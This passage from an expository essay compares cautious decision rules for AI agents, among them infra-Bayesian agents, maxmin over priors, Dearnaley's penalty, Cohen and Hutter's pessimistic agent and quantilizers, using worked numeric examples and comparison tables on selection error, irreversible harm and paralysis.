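Dearnaley likens his rule to infra-Bayesianism, a worst-case decision theory for agents that can't represent the whole world accurately. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some parts of the world and leave others unspecified. The agent then applies maxmin to the set. This rule resembles Dearnaley's in its pessimism, but it doesn't subtract more when there are more plans.

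*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the update rule that infra-Bayesian agents use to keep to their plans. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent adds to each distribution's score the amount those outcomes would have contributed to the expected value.

For example, suppose Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls, k black balls and 60 − k yellow balls. Yellow pays 100 dollars, and the agent learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. The offset is 100 × (60 − k)/90. Betting on black adds 100 × k/90, for a total of 67 dollars whatever k is. Betting on red adds 33 dollars, for a total of only 33 in the worst case, when the urn has no yellow balls. The agent therefore keeps to its plan and bets on black. If yellow pays nothing, there is no offset and the agent bets on red. Like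 Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, it is dynamically consistent because its choice depends on payoffs that are no longer possible.

Consistency doesn't ensure that the agent learns. In one of Aryal and colleagues' tests, one option pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change at every step. The agent always picks the second option, even if the first has paid better for a long time. This is sensible if an opponent controls the odds, but wasteful if the odds are stable.

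Another experiment tested a learning agent on two options that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better-paying option occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case over whether the world is risky but uses ordinary probabilities for everything else. The table gives the median total regret.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian's assumed share | Bayesian's regret | Infra-Bayesian's regret |
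|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The worst-case rule protects against a badly wrong prior but gives up a lot when the world is usually safe. Only a very wrong prior could do the Bayesian this much damage. The results imply that using the trapped option loses about 9.6 on average each time, and avoiding a safe one unnecessarily loses 0.4. A Bayesian who knows which option yields more will therefore avoid it whenever the chance of a trap is above 4%. Someone with no idea whether the world is risky would be unlikely to choose a prior of 1%.

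Other infra-Bayesian results concern repeated choices. In each round, the learner chooses an option, and an adversary picks the outcome's distribution from a set that depends on that option. The learner has to discover these sets. Regret is how far the learner falls short of what it could guarantee if it knew them. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved that for a class of linear problems, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round tends to zero. It left open when a learner can achieve this with feasible computation.

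Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case with a fast algorithm and the same growth rate, and showed that several slight generalisations are NP-hard, so they probably have no fast algorithm. Their learner is only partly pessimistic. It assumes that the adversary will do its worst, but where it doesn't yet know what the adversary can do, it tries the options that might turn out well. This is a good way to learn if the learner can recover from its mistakes, but the regret bound is little reassurance if the first bad choice is fatal.

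### One menu under several rules

Suppose an agent has a default option worth 0.5 and three plans whose estimated values have independent normal errors. The correct prior for the plans has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The table shows each option's score under several rules. The last column gives the worst-case score over prior means from −2 to 2.

| Option | Estimate | Standard error | Posterior mean | Minus 2 standard errors | Minus 5 standard errors | Smooth model, θ = 1 | Maxmin over prior means |
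|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Familiar plan | 3 | 1 | 2.40 | 1 | −2 | 2.5 | 2.00 |
| New plan | 6 | 3 | 1.85 | 0 | −9 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| Untried plan | 12 | 6 | 1.20 | 0 | −18 | −6 | −0.60 |

An agent that takes the highest estimate picks the untried plan, which is worth 1.2 on average. Under most of the cautious rules, it picks the familiar plan, which is worth 2.4. If these plans are the leaders among 200,000 close contenders, Dearnaley's penalty of five standard errors makes the agent keep the default, which is worth only 0.5, less than the plan it would have picked with no caution at all.

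The smooth model's column uses the uncorrected estimates. If the agent applies the same θ to its posterior instead, it gets the scores in the last column. With normal errors, this is equivalent to lowering the prior mean by θτ²/2, which is 2 here.

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution. Suppose people would choose the default 60% of the time, the familiar plan 30%, the new plan 9% and the untried plan 1%. With q = 10%, a quantilizer that ranks options by their raw estimates picks the new plan nine times in ten and the untried plan otherwise, for an average of 1.8. With q = 40%, the average is 2.2. If it instead ranks options by posterior mean, with q = 10%, it always picks the familiar plan, so an agent can combine the limit on search with the correction for noise.

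The next table compares the rules more generally. "Dominated" means strictly dominated, and the smooth model again uses uncorrected estimates.

| Rule | Correction for selection | As the number of plans grows | Shared errors | Keeps to its plans | Can choose a dominated plan | Risk of paralysis | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | Exact if the prior is right | Needs no adjustment | Only if the prior includes them | Yes | No | Low | One prior |
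| Maxmin over priors | Enough or too much if the set includes the right prior | Needs no adjustment | Only if the priors include them | Yes if one prior is always worst | No | Moderate | A set of priors |
| Smooth model | Right size only by luck | Penalty stays fixed | Only if its beliefs include them | Not in general | No | High for poorly studied plans | Beliefs and θ |
| Dearnaley's bound | Approximate | Penalty rises slowly | Needs an estimate of their correlation | No | Yes, if it considers impossible values | High | Standard errors and number of contenders |
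| Cohen and Hutter's agent | Enough or too much if the set includes the true model | Needs no adjustment | Only if some model in the set avoids them | Not in general | No | High without a mentor | A prior over models, β and a mentor |
| Quantilizer | Partial | Overestimate stops growing | Limits the harm from any error | Only if it draws a whole plan at once | Yes, because it draws at random | Low if trusted plans are active | A trusted distribution and q |
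| Infra-Bayesian agent | Enough or too much if its set fits the world | Needs no adjustment | Only if its set allows for them | Yes | No | High if its set is wide | A set of hypotheses |

The rules differ most in how they handle shared errors. If the model overrates every new plan by 2, their order stays the same, but the familiar plan is really worth less than the default. Searching longer doesn't make this error worse. But if the model overrates only one kind of plan, the search will find that kind. Every rule except the quantilizer needs some sign of the error in its prior, its set of models or its standard errors. The quantilizer instead relies on the trusted distribution rarely producing plans of that kind.

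### Estimation error and irreversible harm

An agent may be cautious because its estimates are probably too high or because a plan might cause an irreversible loss, and these reasons are easy to confuse. Only the second can still apply once the agent knows the true odds.

Suppose the familiar plan also has a 0.1% chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000, which the earlier estimate left out, and the other two plans are much riskier. The familiar plan is now worth about 1.4 on average and still beats the default. If the loss is 3,000, the plan is worth −0.6 and the agent should keep the default. An ordinary expected utility maximiser makes both choices, even if it knows the 0.1% figure exactly. An agent doesn't need ambiguity aversion to take a rare disaster seriously, as long as it counts all the harm, including any future opportunities the disaster destroys.

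A worst-case rule can handle this badly, because whether it counts a disaster depends on a probability cut-off, regardless of the disaster's size. Suppose an agent like Cohen and Hutter's gives 0.1% probability to a model in which the plan is certain to fail. With the cut-off β at 0.99, the agent leaves that model out and goes ahead even if failure would mean a loss of a million. With β at 0.9995, it includes the model and refuses even if failure would mean a loss of only 10, although the plan would be worth about 2.4 on average.

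The Bayesian's weak point is the 0.1% estimate, because a search finds plans whose dangers the model has missed. Suppose that only 1 plan in 10,000 is safe, and that the model overlooks the danger in 1 in 100 dangerous plans. About 99% of the plans that look safe are then dangerous. An agent that knows these rates can allow for them, but one that takes each risk estimate at face value will badly underestimate the danger. Both reasons for caution apply here, and the correction matters most when the loss is permanent, because the agent can't learn from the mistake.

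### When worst-case rules forbid too much

Almost any new plan is disastrous under some hypothesis, so if the agent considers a wide enough set of hypotheses, a worst-case rule will reject every new plan and keep the default forever. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The default may not be safe under every hypothesis either. An agent managing a hospital during an epidemic can't protect everyone by doing nothing. If every option has an equally terrible worst case, the rule gives no guidance.

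Dearnaley proposes that the agent run small, safe experiments to gradually widen the range of plans it can trust. This makes sense for an agent that values information, but a maxmin agent may not value it. In the earlier example, the maxmin agent would have paid to avoid a free pilot. Its designers would need to require the experiments separately or give it a mentor who runs them.

The choice of rule depends on what the designers know. If they have records of how earlier plans turned out, including those the model rated highest, they can estimate a prior and use posterior means. If the records are thin, maxmin over a narrow range of priors gives some protection without making the penalty depend on the number of plans. Dearnaley's bound suits an agent that has reliable standard errors but no usable prior, if at least one good plan is well studied. If the designers also distrust the standard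 errors but trust what people normally do, a quantilizer is better because it limits harm from errors that nobody has measured. Cohen and Hutter's agent and the infra-Bayesian agent make more sense where something in the environment might exploit the agent's mistakes, or where a single wrong step would be so harmful that losing many good opportunities to avoid it is acceptable.
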